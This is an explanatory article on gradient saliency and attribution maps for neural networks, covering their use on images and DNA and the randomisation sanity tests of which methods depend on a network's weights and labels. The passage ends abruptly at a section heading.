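# Gradient saliency maps as evidence of which inputs cause a network's prediction

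## What is a gradient saliency map, and what would it be evidence of?

A gradient saliency map shows how strongly one output of a neural network responds to a small change in each part of its input. For a photograph, the map holds one score per pixel, and people usually view it as a heatmap laid over the picture. For a stretch of DNA, it holds one score per base, and biologists often draw the bases as letters whose heights show the scores. The aim is to find out which parts of the input caused a particular prediction, such as which pixels led a network to label a photograph "gazelle", or which bases led it to predict that a protein binds to the sequence.

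The network is typically a classifier. It takes a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ as input and computes a score, called a logit, for each class. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts the network's weights until the right class tends to get the highest score on labelled examples. After training, the weights are fixed, so the logit $S_c$ for a class $c$ is a function of the input that we can differentiate. The input gradient is the list of derivatives $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$, one for each feature, and a single backward pass through the network computes all of them. Papers use "saliency map" loosely for many kinds of heatmap, but in the strict sense it means the input gradient. "Attribution map" is a broader term for any set of scores meant to measure how much each feature of one example matters to the output.

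*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) uses the linear function $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, whose gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$ at every input. Suppose the weights are 3 and 0.5 and the input is (0.1, 4), so the output is 0.3 + 2 = 2.3. The gradient correctly ranks the first input six times as high as the second, since adding 0.01 to the first raises the output by 0.03 and adding 0.01 to the second raises it by 0.005. But the second input contributes 2 of the 2.3. Even in a linear model, then, which input matters more depends on whether one is asking how much the output would change or how much each input contributed to it.

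The use of this derivative on deep image classifiers goes back to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), who credited Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique from 2010. In a linear model, the size of a weight gives the importance of its pixel. They extended this idea to deep networks with a first-order Taylor expansion, since close to a given image the logit is approximately a linear function whose weights are the gradient at that image. For each colour pixel, they kept the largest absolute value among its red, green and blue derivatives. They interpreted the map as showing which pixels "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most", and expected those pixels to lie on the object. The claim about small changes follows from calculus, but the expectation about the object is a guess about how trained networks behave, and many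 later studies have tested it.

They differentiated the class's logit rather than its probability, which can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall. They give this reason in the same paper when discussing a related technique, which generates an image that scores highly for a class.

### Methods built on the gradient

The plainest extension is gradient × input, which multiplies each derivative by the input's own value:

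$$x_i \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, motivate gradient times input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if one set the input to zero. In the linear example, it gives 0.3 and 2.0, the two contributions. But if black has the value 0, a black ball on a white background gets a score of zero no matter how much the classifier depends on it, as Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad*.

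Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $x'$ to the input:

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients to credit a feature even where the network's response has levelled off and the gradient at the input is zero. The method compares the input with a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of features, such as a black image or a shuffled DNA sequence. The scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness.

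SmoothGrad leaves the gradient as it is but averages the saliency map $M_c$ over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Raw saliency maps look speckled, perhaps because the derivative fluctuates sharply over tiny distances, so Smilkov and colleagues smoothed them. When they gradually altered an image by an amount too small for a person to notice, the derivatives for a single pixel changed markedly, though the network kept classifying the image correctly. They judged the smoothed maps by eye because they had no right answer to compare them with, and they acknowledged that the speckle might accurately reflect what the network does.

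Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. Most image networks contain ReLU units, which pass on their input if it is positive and give zero otherwise. In ordinary backpropagation the signal travels back through such a unit only if the unit was active. Guided Backpropagation also requires the returning signal $R$ to be positive:

$$R^{\,l} = \mathbf{1}[z^{\,l} > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R^{\,l+1} > 0]\;R^{\,l+1}$$

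where $z^l$ is the unit's input at layer $l$. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced the rule to block signals from neurons that lower the activation they wanted to picture. The pictures came out sharper. They were also no longer gradients, as the paper acknowledges.

Grad-CAM works at a coarser level. A convolutional network slides small filters over its input and stores the responses of each filter in a grid, a feature map. Grad-CAM weights each feature map $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the logit over that map's $Z$ cells, then adds the maps up:

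$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) chose the last convolutional layer because they expected it to offer the best compromise between recognising parts of objects and preserving their locations. The outer ReLU keeps only evidence in favour of the class. The resulting map is small, 14 by 14 cells for the older image networks they used, so software has to enlarge it to fit the picture.

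DeepLIFT drops the derivative for finite differences. It measures every unit against the value that the unit takes on a reference input (the same idea as a baseline) and shares out the difference $\Delta t$ in the output, so that

$$\sum_i C_i = \Delta t$$

where $C_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$. In the simplest version, the ratio of a unit's change in output to its change in input takes the place of the derivative. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, argue for this on the ground that a unit can carry information even where its gradient is zero. For DNA they used either the average background frequencies of the bases as the reference, or several shuffled copies of the sequence.

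On the two-input linear model with a baseline of zero, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT all return $w_ix_i$, while SmoothGrad returns the weights. The methods differ more when the function is nonlinear. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$, the smaller input. The Shapley–Shubik method, which economists devised for sharing costs, assigns half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two answers somewhat subjective.

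The stalemate has a structural cause, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*. There are as many unknown scores as features and only one prediction to divide among them, so infinitely many divisions fit. Researchers who design methods therefore narrow the choice with axioms such as completeness. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others found counterexamples to the 2017 claims that Integrated Gradients is unique, and supply four new sets of axioms that do single it out within a class of methods. Such a theorem shows how to divide the credit under certain rules, but not whether that division matches what a trained network uses. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that no attribution method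 is free of assumptions, and ask researchers to report the baseline, path or rule along with the map.

### DNA as an input

DNA is a string of four bases, A, C, G and T. To feed it to a network, programmers write each base as four numbers, one of which is 1 and the rest 0: A becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), C becomes (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. This is one-hot encoding, and it turns a sequence of $L$ bases into a table of $L$ rows and four columns. A filter in the first convolutional layer is a smaller table of weights $w_{mn}$ that slides along the sequence. At position $i$ its response is

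$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{m}\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_{mn}\, x_{i+m,\,n}\Big)$$

Each row of the input contains a single 1, so the inner sum picks out the filter's weight for the base at that position. The filter adds these weights across positions, and the total measures how well the sequence matches a short pattern. *DeepCAPE*, a network for finding enhancers (stretches of DNA that raise the activity of genes), has 128 such filters in its first layer, each eight bases long.

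Biologists hope to find short patterns there. Transcription factors are proteins that regulate genes by binding to DNA, and each tends to bind a particular set of short sequences, called its motif. A filter can learn to match a motif, and deeper layers can then register combinations of motifs and the distances between them. But Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, note that first-layer filters do not reliably learn motifs unless the network's design encourages this, and *Genomics enters the deep learning era* warns that the information may be scattered over all the layers. This is one reason researchers turn to attribution maps, which take the whole network into account. On one-hot input, gradient × input keeps only the derivative for the base that is present, since the other three entries are zero.

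A small experiment in *Not Just A Black Box* illustrates how such a map works and how it can fail. The researchers trained a network to distinguish artificial 200-base sequences containing both GATA and CAGATG from those containing only one of the two patterns. A network that does this well has to use both. In the sequence they plotted, DeepLIFT gave high scores to both patterns, but gradient × input missed GATA.

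Biologists also want to know about variants, positions at which the DNA of individuals differs, usually by a single base. The obvious way to score a variant is to run the network on both versions of the sequence and subtract one prediction from the other. In silico mutagenesis does this for every possible single-base change. *Global importance analysis* (Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues, 2021) describes the result as a table with four rows, one per base, and $L$ columns, one per position. Each entry is the prediction for the mutated sequence minus the prediction for the original. A 200-base sequence requires running the network on 600 mutated sequences, whereas a gradient requires one backward pass. But every entry in the table records the effect of a change that could really occur in DNA.

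The deletion test also alters inputs, but it does so to evaluate a map. The tester removes features in order of their score, highest first, and measures how fast the prediction falls. A steep fall suggests that the map found features the network relies on. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a version for images that randomly varies the intensities of the top-scoring pixels. They object that the altered image may be unlike the training images, and the prediction might fall for that reason alone. They report that no empirical test they could think of distinguished such artefacts from faults in the network or the attribution method, so they turned to axioms.

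### Three claims that a map might support

If a map gives a feature a high score, the weakest conclusion we can draw is that the output is locally sensitive to that feature. This means that a slight change in the feature's value, with everything else held fixed, changes the logit at a high rate. The input gradient is this rate by definition, so for a gradient saliency map the conclusion only requires that the code is correct. Guided Backpropagation does not guarantee local sensitivity, because it is not a derivative.

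Most readers take a heatmap to mean something stronger, that the network relies on the highlighted features to reach its prediction. A map that correctly shows this reliance is called faithful. Reliance depends on what the network would have predicted without a feature, not on its response to an infinitesimal change. Anyone with access to the network can test this by running it on altered inputs, though they must first decide what "without" means. Nagai and colleagues distinguish removing a pattern from its sequence, which tests whether the pattern is necessary for the prediction, from inserting it into random sequences, which tests whether it is sufficient. Randomisation tests give less direct evidence, by checking whether the map changes when someone scrambles the network's weights or its training labels.

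Biologists and doctors usually care whether the feature is a cause in the world, for example whether this motif makes the protein bind or this variant alters the activity of the gene. Experiments on the network alone can't show this. Koo and colleagues acknowledge this limit in describing their own method, which embeds a pattern in many sequences and averages the change in prediction. The method measures a causal effect on the network's prediction, which reflects the biology only as well as the network has learned it. Measuring the effect on binding directly would require making the same sequences and running the assay. Sarpong and Commey make the general point that attribution scores become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that researchers rarely state those assumptions.

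A network can rely on a very different feature from the one that causes the outcome it predicts. Suppose a protein binds only the motif GGGCGG, but the bound sequences in the training data happen to come from parts of the genome with a high GC content (the fraction of bases that are G or C), while the unbound ones come from anywhere in the genome. GC content then separates the two groups fairly well, both in the training data and in any test data collected the same way. Suppose the network has learned to use only GC content, and computes the logit $20g - 10$ for a 200-base sequence, where $g$ is the GC content. A sequence with 60 percent G and C gets a logit of 2, so the network classifies it as bound, and one with 40 percent gets −2 and is classified as unbound.

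Each G or C adds 0.1 to this logit, wherever it is in the sequence, so gradient × input gives 0.1 to every G and C and zero to every A and T. In silico mutagenesis gives consistent results. Changing a G to a C has no effect, and changing it to an A lowers the logit by 0.1, whether or not the G is in the motif. Rewriting the whole motif as AAATAA lowers the logit from 2 to 1.4, the same drop as replacing any other six Gs and Cs with As and Ts. The map is therefore right about both what the network is sensitive to and what it relies on, but it is wrong about the cell, where destroying the motif would stop the binding and changing six Gs and Cs elsewhere would make no difference.

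The error can be hard to spot. If the motif sits in a patch of As and Ts, its six letters will appear in the map as a distinct block, and a biologist who knows the motif may well conclude that the network has detected it. Reordering the letters to GCGGGG would reveal the error, because it would destroy the motif without changing the logit.

Real datasets contain shortcuts of this sort. Krützfeldt, Schubach and Kircher (2020), in *The impact of different negative training data on regulatory sequence predictions*, matched the GC content of their inactive sequences to that of the active ones, partly because laboratory handling recovers GC-rich DNA more readily. *Genome-wide prediction of topoisomerase IIβ binding by architectural factors and chromatin accessibility* shows how much an unmatched comparison can inflate a model's accuracy. Models that used only the sequence predicted the binding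 sites of topoisomerase IIβ, an enzyme that acts on the twisting of DNA, with 64 to 75 percent accuracy against random stretches of the genome. Their accuracy fell to 55 to 63 percent against stretches with the same GC content, so around ten points had come from composition.

GC content may not always be a decoy. In *A widespread role of the motif environment in transcription factor binding*, adding it to models built on other features improved the prediction of binding by roughly 3 to 7 percent, even for measurements made outside the cell. *Identification of determinants of differential chromatin accessibility* provides more direct evidence, from inserting designed sequences into the genomes of living cells and measuring how accessible the DNA became to proteins. Sequences with a string of suitable motifs opened the DNA equally well at high and low GC content, so the motifs work on their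 own. In embryonic stem cells, however, GC-rich sequences designed to be neutral were also highly accessible. This experiment raises the possibility that a map that spread its scores over every G and C would be partly right about those cells.

Sometimes the misleading pattern comes from the assay. DNase-seq locates accessible DNA by letting an enzyme, DNase I, cut it, and the enzyme cuts some sequences more readily than others. *ChromBPNet* reports that when networks were trained to predict DNase-seq results, DeepLIFT scores for the total signal in a region highlighted well-known transcription factor motifs. Scores for the detailed shape of the signal also highlighted the enzyme's sequence preferences, which appeared somewhat more often than the motifs. Because these preferences shape the data, using them helps a network predict it. A faithful map will therefore show them, even though they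 play no part in how the cell regulates its genes.

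## Which methods react when the network or its labels are randomised?

A faithful map has to depend on the network it describes. Replacing the trained weights with random numbers destroys the network's ability to classify, so a map that looks the same afterwards can't have held much information about how the trained network worked. Adebayo and colleagues built two tests on this idea in 2018. The parameter-randomisation test compares maps from a trained network with maps from the same network after some or all of its weights are randomised. The label-randomisation test compares maps from a network trained on the true labels with maps from a network of the same design trained on shuffled labels.

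The network and label randomisation tests are modelled on the randomisation tests of statistics and are meant to rule methods out. Every attribution method has some invariances, which are changes to the network or the data that don't alter its maps. A method is no use for a task that depends on something to which its maps are invariant. For example, someone debugging a network needs a map that depends on the network's weights.

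### How the tests work

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in two ways. In cascading randomisation, they reset the top layer, which computes the logits, then the layer below it as well, and so on down to the layer that takes the pixels as input. At each stage they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals. In independent randomisation, they reset a single layer and kept the trained weights everywhere else, to find out which layers a map depends on.

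Their largest network was Inception v3, which classifies images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its top five guesses included the right class 93.9 percent of the time. They randomised it block by block, in 17 stages. They also trained two small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. One was a convolutional network with two layers of filters, and the other was a multilayer perceptron, which connects every unit to every unit in the layer below. On new MNIST digits, the convolutional network was 99.2 percent accurate and the perceptron was 98.7 percent accurate. The random weights came from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

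For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of MNIST and Fashion MNIST and trained each network until it got more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels right. Because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the pictures, a network can do this only by memorising them, and it does no better than chance on new pictures. The test compares this network with one that also fits its training data but was trained on the true labels, and so has learned how the pictures relate to them. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the map for a scan is the same whether the network was trained on the real diagnoses or the random ones, it does not explain the relation between scans and diagnoses.

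Both tests need a measure of how similar two maps are. Adebayo and colleagues scaled each map to lie between −1 and 1 and used four measures:

- Spearman rank correlation with signs. It ranks the pixels of each map from the most negative score to the most positive and correlates the two sets of ranks.
- Spearman rank correlation of absolute values, which ranks the pixels by the size of their scores and ignores the sign.
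- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps in small windows, here five pixels wide.
- The correlation of histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). A HOG divides a picture into cells, here 16 by 16 pixels, and records in which directions the brightness changes within each cell.

The rank correlation of signed scores can differ widely from that of their absolute values. Suppose four pixels have the scores (4, −3, 2, −1) in one map and (4, 3, −2, −1) in another. The absolute values are identical, so their rank correlation is 1, but the rank correlation of the signed scores is 0.2.

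For two windows $a$ and $b$, SSIM is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma^2$ the variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. Adebayo and colleagues computed SSIM and HOG only for the ImageNet maps, without taking absolute values.

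To find which scores indicate no similarity, they compared maps for 50 ImageNet photographs with pure noise. For the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, all four measures were within 0.005 of zero. A score well above zero means two maps share some pattern, though the pattern need not come from the network.

### What changed and what did not

The input gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights changed. The Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed, and neither did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map pixel by pixel by the Guided Backpropagation map to get finer detail. Resetting one layer at a time gave the same results. Adebayo and colleagues separately applied Guided Backpropagation to a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. They could barely tell the trained network's map from that of a network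 with entirely random weights.

The result for Grad-CAM is less clear than "passes" suggests. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores clustered with those of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM at the top of the similarity scale. This may be because Grad-CAM maps are smooth blobs, which look alike inside a five-pixel window even when they lie on different parts of the picture. The evidence that Grad-CAM is sensitive to the weights therefore has to come from the other measures and from inspecting the maps.

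The results for Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients depended on the measure. The main demonstration used a photograph of a junco, a small bird, and its outline remained visible in both maps after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised. The rank correlation of absolute values, SSIM and HOG similarity also stayed high. But the rank correlation with signs fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, and on Inception v3 its curve was the same for both methods as for the plain gradient. Both methods' maps therefore kept the pattern of large and small scores but not their signs, and that pattern is what people see when a heatmap shows absolute values.

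The label test gave similar results. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit when the network was trained on random labels, so they would look plausible to someone who had not seen the originals. Many signs flipped in the gradient × input and Integrated Gradients maps, but the digit stayed easy to recognise. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

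"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (Adebayo et al., 2018) concludes that methods which fail its randomisation tests are unsuitable for tasks that depend on the model or the data. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that the choice of classification tasks confounds the results.

### How the picture gets into the map

The split result has a simple source, which the linear model makes plain. There the gradient and SmoothGrad return the weights $w$, while Integrated Gradients multiplies them, feature by feature, by the difference between input and baseline:

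$$(x - x') \odot w$$

If the weights are random, the gradient map is white noise. With a black baseline, the Integrated Gradients map is the same noise multiplied by the image, so it is a noisy copy of the image.

Adebayo and colleagues tested this without a network. They multiplied an ImageNet photograph by each of two random vectors and compared the products. The photograph dominated both, even when the vectors were very different. They warned that methods that multiply the input by the gradient could mostly be returning the input, since the gradients of deep image classifiers also tend to look noisy.

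A short calculation shows why the signs and the sizes behave so differently. Let $u$ and $v$ be the gradients of two unrelated networks at the same pixel, independent of each other and of the image, with the same distribution, and as often positive as negative. Across the pixels of an image,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(xu,\, xv) = 0, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(|xu|,\, |xv|) = \mathrm{Var}(|x|)\,\big(\mathbb{E}|u|\big)^2$$

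The signed products are uncorrelated, but their absolute values are correlated whenever some pixels are larger than others, because a large pixel makes both products large. For a digit with a fifth of its pixels at 1 and the rest at 0, and normally distributed gradients, the ordinary correlation between the absolute values is 0.58. Most of the agreement comes from the black background, where both maps must be zero. This fits the report by Adebayo and colleagues that the effect was especially strong on MNIST.

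Multiplication by the input can't be the whole story, because Guided Backpropagation doesn't multiply by the input and its maps still show the object. Here the culprit may be the convolutional design. Adebayo and colleagues analysed about the simplest convolutional network there is, in which one 3 × 3 filter $w$ slides over a grey image, each response goes through a ReLU, and the output is the sum of the results:

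$$f(x) = \sum_{i,j} \mathrm{ReLU}\big((w * x)_{ij}\big)$$

For a pixel away from the border, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

where $a$ is 1 for a unit that is active and 0 for one that is not. So the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. In a uniform patch of the image all nine are in the same state, and every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge some are active and some are not, and the gradient is different.

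A single row of pixels with brightness 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 can illustrate this. Suppose the filter computes three times the right-hand neighbour, minus the pixel itself, minus three times the left-hand neighbour. Where the row is flat, the response is −1 or −2, so the ReLU outputs zero and passes back no gradient. Only the two units next to the step are active, with responses of 2 and 1. Leaving aside the ends of the row, the gradient is −3, −4, 2 and 3 at the four pixels around the step and zero everywhere else. The map therefore marks the edge even though the filter is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many convolutional layers, but they prove it only for this network.

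This led them to compare saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes of brightness and uses neither a network nor labels. For photographs of a junco, some corn and a terrier, the edge detector's output closely resembled several of the maps. The closest matches came from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, which were also the methods least sensitive to randomisation. The resemblance is a problem for anyone who judges a map by eye. Because a bird's outline lies on the bird, an edge detector will highlight the "right" part of the picture without using any information about birds, and a viewer who expects an explanation is likely to see one.

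Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that even maps that do not depend on the weights may contain some information about the network's architecture. Random convolutional networks are useful for tasks such as removing noise from images, so the architecture alone contributes a good deal to performance on these tasks. Adebayo and colleagues would accept such a map only for purposes where knowledge of the architecture is enough.

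### Why Guided Backpropagation redraws its input

The one-filter network shows that edges can appear without training, but it doesn't explain why Guided Backpropagation gives clean pictures when the plain gradient of the same network is noise. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains this for a network with one layer of random filters, a ReLU and a random output layer. It proves that with enough filters, the Guided Backpropagation map for any class is approximately the input image, while the gradient is approximately random noise.

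The argument is easiest to follow for a single image patch $y$. Each filter $w$ responds to the patch, and a weight $V$ connects that response to the logit. The entries of $w$ and the weights $V$ are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. A filter contributes to the map only if it is active, meaning $w \cdot y > 0$. Every active filter points partly in the direction of the patch. Averaging over many of them cancels the components perpendicular to the patch and leaves a faint copy of it.

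In the ordinary gradient each active filter counts with its weight $V$, which is positive or negative with equal probability, so the copies cancel as well. Guided Backpropagation discards the negative weights and all the remaining copies add up. The average contribution is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(V,0)\; w\; \mathbf{1}[w\cdot y>0]\big] = \frac{c^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

which is a positive multiple of the patch. The class has dropped out of the formula, because for every class the discarded weights leave the same positive average. Putting the patches back in their places gives the picture.

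The number of filters required depends on the patch size. For 3 × 3 colour patches, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1. Without local patches, this fails in practice. A random network in which every hidden unit was connected to the whole image gave a worse picture with 70,000 hidden units than a convolutional one gave with 64 filters. They therefore attribute the sharp pictures to the extra ReLU in the backward pass and the local connections of convolutional networks.

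Trained weights are not random, so the theorem doesn't carry over directly. Nie and colleagues argue that a trained network recovers part of the image, because its filters respond to certain patterns, such as edges, and patches without these patterns don't appear in the map. In VGG-16, a standard ImageNet classifier with 13 convolutional layers and three dense ones, they also found that the weights into different units of the first dense layer had nearly the same distribution. Backpropagating from any of these units therefore gives nearly the same picture, so the map depends little on how a particular class combines them.

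Their experiments with VGG-16 are consistent with this account. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, the gradient maps for two randomly chosen classes differed much more than the Guided Backpropagation maps did. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby (a tall fur hat). The gradient map changed a great deal, but the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

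Randomising the weights in the dense layers made almost no difference to the Guided Backpropagation map, but randomising the first convolutional layer alone made it blurry. When every layer was random, the map reproduced the photograph in full detail, including the background, much of which the trained network's map left out.

This conflicts with the claim by Adebayo and colleagues that Guided Backpropagation maps did not change however much of the network they randomised. The discrepancy comes from a bug in the code for the 2018 tests. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie* that the bug kept the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when the early layers were randomised. It may have contributed to some of the most dramatic pictures. With correct code, the finding is narrower but still damaging. Guided Backpropagation depends on the early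 convolutional layers, which detect simple patterns, and is largely insensitive to the layers that decide between classes.

### How other modified rules lose the upper layers

Guided Backpropagation is one of a family of methods that replace the gradient with a modified rule. Sixt and colleagues tested eight of them and found that all but DeepLIFT gave maps that did not depend on the later layers. They used a property of matrices to show why this happens for several of these methods.

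The best-known member of the family is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts with the logit of a class, treats it as a quantity of "relevance", and passes it down layer by layer, with each unit dividing its share among the units that feed it. In the variant called the $z^+$ rule, only positive contributions count. If $h_j$ is the activity of unit $j$ and $w_{ij}$ its weight into unit $i$ of the next layer, then unit $i$ passes down to unit $j$ the fraction

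$$\frac{\max(w_{ij}h_j,\, 0)}{\sum_k \max(w_{ik}h_k,\, 0)}$$

Each layer is then a matrix of such fractions, and the map is the product of these matrices applied to the relevance at the top. None of the fractions is negative. Sixt and colleagues proved that under fairly general conditions a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which one can write as $c\gamma^{T}$ for two vectors $c$ and $\gamma$. Applied to any vector $v$, it gives

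$$c\,\gamma^{T}v = (\gamma^{T}v)\,c$$

The top of the network determines $v$, which now affects only the number $\gamma^{T}v$. The pattern $c$ is the same for every class, and software removes the effect of the number when it rescales the map for display.

The convergence can be quick. Suppose a network has two units in each layer, and every layer passes relevance down through

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 \\ 0.4 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

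One map starts with all the relevance on one class at the top, (1, 0), and a second starts with all of it on the other class, (0, 1). One layer down, the maps are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7), which rank the two units in opposite order. Four layers down from the top, they are (0.433, 0.567) and (0.425, 0.575), and the heatmaps would look the same. Each multiplication mixes the two starting vectors with positive weights, which always brings them closer together. The ordinary gradient avoids this because real weight matrices contain negative numbers, which can push the vectors apart again.

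Sixt and colleagues looked for the effect in VGG-16, the deeper ResNet-50 and a six-layer network, using 200 images. They compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. On a photograph containing a cat and a dog, the LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. When they randomised VGG-16 from the top down, the converging methods kept an SSIM close to 1 even after some convolutional layers were random.

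They also bypassed the weights, fed two random relevance vectors into the top of the network, and measured the cosine of the angle between the results lower down, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. It reached at least 0.99 for every method they tested this way except DeepLIFT and a version of LRP that keeps negative contributions. In networks built from linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, that version is the same as gradient × input.

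DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets each influence the other at every layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed this influence as a check, the method converged as the theory predicts. Several proposed fixes for LRP worked less well. One subtracts the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen class, which makes the result more class-specific but does not stop the convergence. Another restricts the rule that includes negative contributions to the dense layers. On VGG-16 its maps did change under randomisation, but the upper layers could only brighten or dim whole regions, not pick out different details within them.

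The matrix argument doesn't cover Guided Backpropagation, which also fails, because that method applies a ReLU to the returning signal and so its backward pass isn't a product of fixed matrices. Sixt and colleagues rely on the analysis by Nie and colleagues for that case. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers one theory for both groups of methods, with milder assumptions.

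If so many popular methods ignore the layers that make the decision, it is surprising that few people noticed. Sixt and colleagues point out that standard image datasets show one class of object per picture, so a map that is the same for every class still highlights the right object. When a map looks wrong, it is also easy to blame the network. They allow that the fault may sometimes be harmless, for example when researchers use LRP on brain scans to locate signs of Alzheimer's disease, because local, low-level features may be enough for that prediction.

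### Text and object detectors

The image problem partly disappears when the input is text. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) trained the language model BERT to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, then randomised it from the top down. The Integrated Gradients maps changed at once, with or without the multiplier $(x - x')$, and their cosine similarity to the original maps was typically close to zero. On photographs, with Inception, maps with the multiplier kept the outline of the object and had about twice the SSIM of maps without it.

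Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute the difference to how BERT represents words. Each word enters the network as a long list of numbers, and they add up the scores of those numbers to get one score for the word. Positive and negative scores cancel, and unlike an image, the list has no visible shape, such as a bird's outline, that could show through.

However, the contrast between text and images is smaller than it looks, because they used cosine similarity for text and SSIM for images. When they computed the signed rank correlation for photographs, it also dropped to about zero after the first layer, with and without the multiplier, as in the 2018 tests. They advise users to look at a map with and without the multiplier to see how much of the pattern comes from the input.

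Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied the tests to networks that draw a box around each object and name it. They tested Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and the SmoothGrad versions of both on three detectors, and found that the outcome depended more on the detector than on the method. They scored the maps on criteria such as whether the texture changed and whether the randomised network's map resembled an edge detector's output. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, the most recent of the detectors, and 5 on the older SSD. On Faster R-CNN, the two versions of Guided Backpropagation scored 1 and the two versions of Integrated Gradients scored 5. The exact scores don't mean much, because the researchers used only 15 images and devised the scale themselves.

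Guided Backpropagation's good result on EfficientDet-D0 is expected from the theory. The method discards negative signals only at ReLU units, and Padmanabhan and colleagues note that this detector has none, so it behaves like the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN, the random networks produced a checkerboard pattern that kept SSIM high even as the pattern shifted across the image.

For the label test, Padmanabhan and colleagues trained SSD to find marine debris, once with the true labels and once with random class labels and distorted bounding boxes. None of the methods failed the test. For some objects, though, the maps from the two networks differed only in intensity and texture, and they suggest testing each class of object separately.

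## What does passing or failing a randomisation test show?

Adebayo and colleagues asked only that a map should change when the network changes, and even their critics accept this. They disagree about how to interpret the experiments. A map may look the same after randomisation because the method ignores the weights, or because of the similarity measure, the choice of images, or the layers the tester left intact. A map can also change completely for reasons unrelated to explaining the network.

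### Signs and shared zeros

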